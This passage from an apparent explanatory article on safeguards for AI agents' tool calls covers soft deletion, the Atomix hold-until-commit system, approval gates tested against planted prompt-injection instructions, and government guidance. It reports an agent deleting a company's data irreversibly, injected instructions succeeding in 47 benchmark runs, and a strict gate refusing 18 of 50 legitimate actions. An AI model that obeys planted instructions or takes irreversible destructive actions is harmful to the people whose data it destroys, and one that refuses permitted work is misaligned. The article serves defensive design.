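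Fokou's evaluation tests the checks but not recovery. It sent 280 harmful tool calls directly to the checks, as if an attacker had taken over the agent, and the default configuration blocked 277. A stricter configuration blocked all 280 but also refused 18 of 50 legitimate actions. Saved copies are supposed to deal with whatever gets past the checks, but a copy could have reversed only one of the three calls that got through, which deleted a temporary file. The other two sent a request to an outside address and listed the computer's environment variables, which often include passwords.

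### Delaying a deletion

Soft deletion marks data as deleted but keeps them for a set time, as Railway does for 48 hours. The data are lost only if nobody notices the mistake in that time, so *q* becomes the chance that nobody does. If the shop's staff would notice nine in ten mistaken deletions in time, the expected loss from an unapproved deletion falls from 200 dollars to about 20. A 2-dollar question would still be worth asking if the person answering paid attention. With the shop's figures, the window makes the question unnecessary only if staff notice more than 99.1 per cent of mistakes in time.

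A longer delay before permanent deletion helps, and so does telling people that a deletion is pending. The delay must apply to every route that can delete the data. The PocketOS agent used an older route that deleted at once. If the agent can also empty the recycle bin, two bad calls can still delete the data permanently. Some deletions shouldn't be delayed, though. For example, a shop may have to remove a customer's address completely when the customer asks.

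### Holding effects until the task is settled

A harness can delay sending an email, though it can't soft-delete one that has been sent. Atomix, the system by Mohammadi and colleagues, does this for whole tasks. For each tool, a developer writes an adapter, a short piece of code that specifies what a call touches, what kind of effect it has and how to compensate for that effect.

Mohammadi and colleagues distinguish effects that can wait from effects that can't. A bufferable effect, such as writing a local file, can wait until the task is settled. An externalized effect happens at once, such as a call to a remote service that makes a booking. This is a separate matter from reversibility. Printing a document takes place on the user's own equipment, but nobody can undo it. Atomix combines the two distinctions as follows:

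| Kind of effect | When the agent makes the call | If the task commits | If the task aborts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, perhaps at a cost | Runs the tool | Keeps the effect | Runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Stores the call and reports it as staged | Runs the tool | Discards the call |
| Irreversible | Holds the call and reports it as queued | Runs the tool | Discards the call |

To decide when a task is settled, Atomix numbers each call by its place in the sequence of work. It commits a group of calls only when all earlier work on the resources they touch has finished. If agent A's work on an order is number 5 and agent B's is number 6, B's confirmation email waits until A's work has committed or aborted. Atomix also aborts and retries B's work if the order has changed since B read it. Agents working on different orders don't wait for each other.

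Mohammadi and colleagues also tested other methods in their test with 500 invalid messages. The messages became invalid for five reasons, including a tool failure, a timeout and the choice of a different plan.

| Method | Invalid messages sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Reserve first, then confirm or cancel | 0 |
| Locks, a log and an explicit hold on emails | 0 |
| Restore a checkpoint and replay | 200 |
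| Saga with compensations | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |
| Atomix, with the message wrongly classified | 300 |

The saga did badly because a compensation runs after the message has been sent. The three methods that sent nothing all held the message back, so the result supports holding messages back in general more than it supports Atomix. Mohammadi and colleagues argue for their own version because it needs about 17 lines of code per tool, while the other two need about 50 and 30.

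The last row shows how much this protection depends on the class. In a separate test of labelling errors, a wrong class allowed 17 irreversible effects in 200 trials, and a missing compensation allowed 35. These tests measure the damage from a wrong label, not how often developers write one. As a precaution, a harness could hold any call whose class is unknown. This would delay the call, but a delay is often less disruptive than asking the user a question. Holding the call wouldn't work if the agent needed the result to continue, such as the reference number from a flight booking.

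Atomix also helped agents finish tasks when tools failed, but restoring checkpoints, a simpler method, worked about as well. The researchers ran 30 simulated customer-service tasks in which each tool call had a 30 per cent chance of a fault. Agents completed 57 per cent of the tasks cleanly with Atomix, 53 per cent with checkpoints, 7 per cent with sagas and none without protection. In a larger comparison at a 10 per cent fault rate, with 114 runs per method, the rates were 59 per cent with Atomix and 54 per cent with checkpoints, a difference that could be due to chance. Atomix had a clearer advantage over checkpoints in the test with invalid messages.

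Holding an effect until the task is settled doesn't check whether the effect is a good idea. In 22 trials with an invalid change, Atomix committed the change every time, and it blocked the changes only when the researchers added a separate check before the commit. If the shop's agent finishes its task normally, 400 customers will still get the email wrongly telling them that their orders are cancelled. But the hold lets staff review all of a task's outgoing messages and payments together, so they answer one question per task instead of one per call.

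Atomix also releases held effects one at a time. If a task ends with a payment and an email, and the email fails after the payment goes through, the task is left half finished. Atomix records what went out, but it can't make two outside services commit together.

### What a gate would have asked about

Waghmare and Sufi's replay of 2,158 recorded runs also shows how many questions different gates would trigger. The runs came from the AgentDojo and τ²-bench benchmarks, and all used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 949 of them, the benchmark had planted instructions for the agent to find. The attack succeeded in 47 of those runs, and the researchers could trace 29 of the successes to a particular action.

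The session guard, which is stricter about outgoing calls once an agent has read data, exempts destinations on an approved list. The list was empty in the replay. The table compares the guard with simpler rules and with variations on itself:

| Gate | Attack actions that trigger a question, out of 29 | Questions in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity tools | 9 | 1,087 |
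| Ask about every tool that writes | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Session guard, with web reads treated as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session guard, with copies of files saved first | 29 | 1,903 |

The guard covered 11 attack actions that the read/write rule missed, all because it treated a web read as a possible disclosure. When it treated web reads as ordinary reads, it covered the same number as the rule. This is a good reason to check web requests after an agent has read private data, but it doesn't show that tracking the session helps against other kinds of attack. Treating web reads as disclosures added only 13 questions in these benchmarks, though it could add many more for an agent that browses all day.

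Saving copies removed only one question from the harmless runs. Of the 59 times an agent added text to a file, 15 met the conditions for a saved copy, and 14 of those were in runs with planted instructions. Benchmarks with more file editing might show a larger benefit.

The guard's questions were counted in the replay, but nobody answered them. If people refused attack actions as rarely as Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, they would have stopped about 4 of the 29. The number of questions makes inattention more likely, since the guard would have asked at least one in 651 of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded (about 85 per cent).

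### What official guidance requires

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop with about 140 experts on how to classify agents' tools. NIST's summary, *Lessons Learned from the Consortium* (August 2025), lists reversibility as one question in a risk-based approach, alongside the severity of possible harms. It then describes two classifications, one by what a tool does and the other by whether it can write and whether its environment is trusted. Neither uses reversibility, and the summary doesn't link reversibility to human approval.

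MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced the framework on 22 January. IMDA, the government body that developed it, advises organisations to define checkpoints that require human approval, "such as high-stakes or irreversible actions". It cites automation bias, people's tendency to trust an automated system too readily, as the reason.

Australia's guidance is less specific about timing. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government*, announced in June 2026, offers best practice that agencies are expected to apply. One criterion includes "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions". Intervention could mean approval beforehand, but the agency's introduction describes systems that run on their own while people observe and step in when needed.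 Jer Crane said that the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so an observer would have had little chance to step in. An agency that relied on observation alone could satisfy the wording and still intervene too late to stop an irreversible action.

The asking rule supports IMDA's decision to list high stakes as well as irreversibility, since the expected loss depends on both. IMDA also tells organisations to audit regularly whether human oversight remains effective. An organisation could do this by occasionally planting dangerous requests that can't run, as the Claude Code experiment did, and recording how many its staff refuse, which would measure *r* for its own staff.
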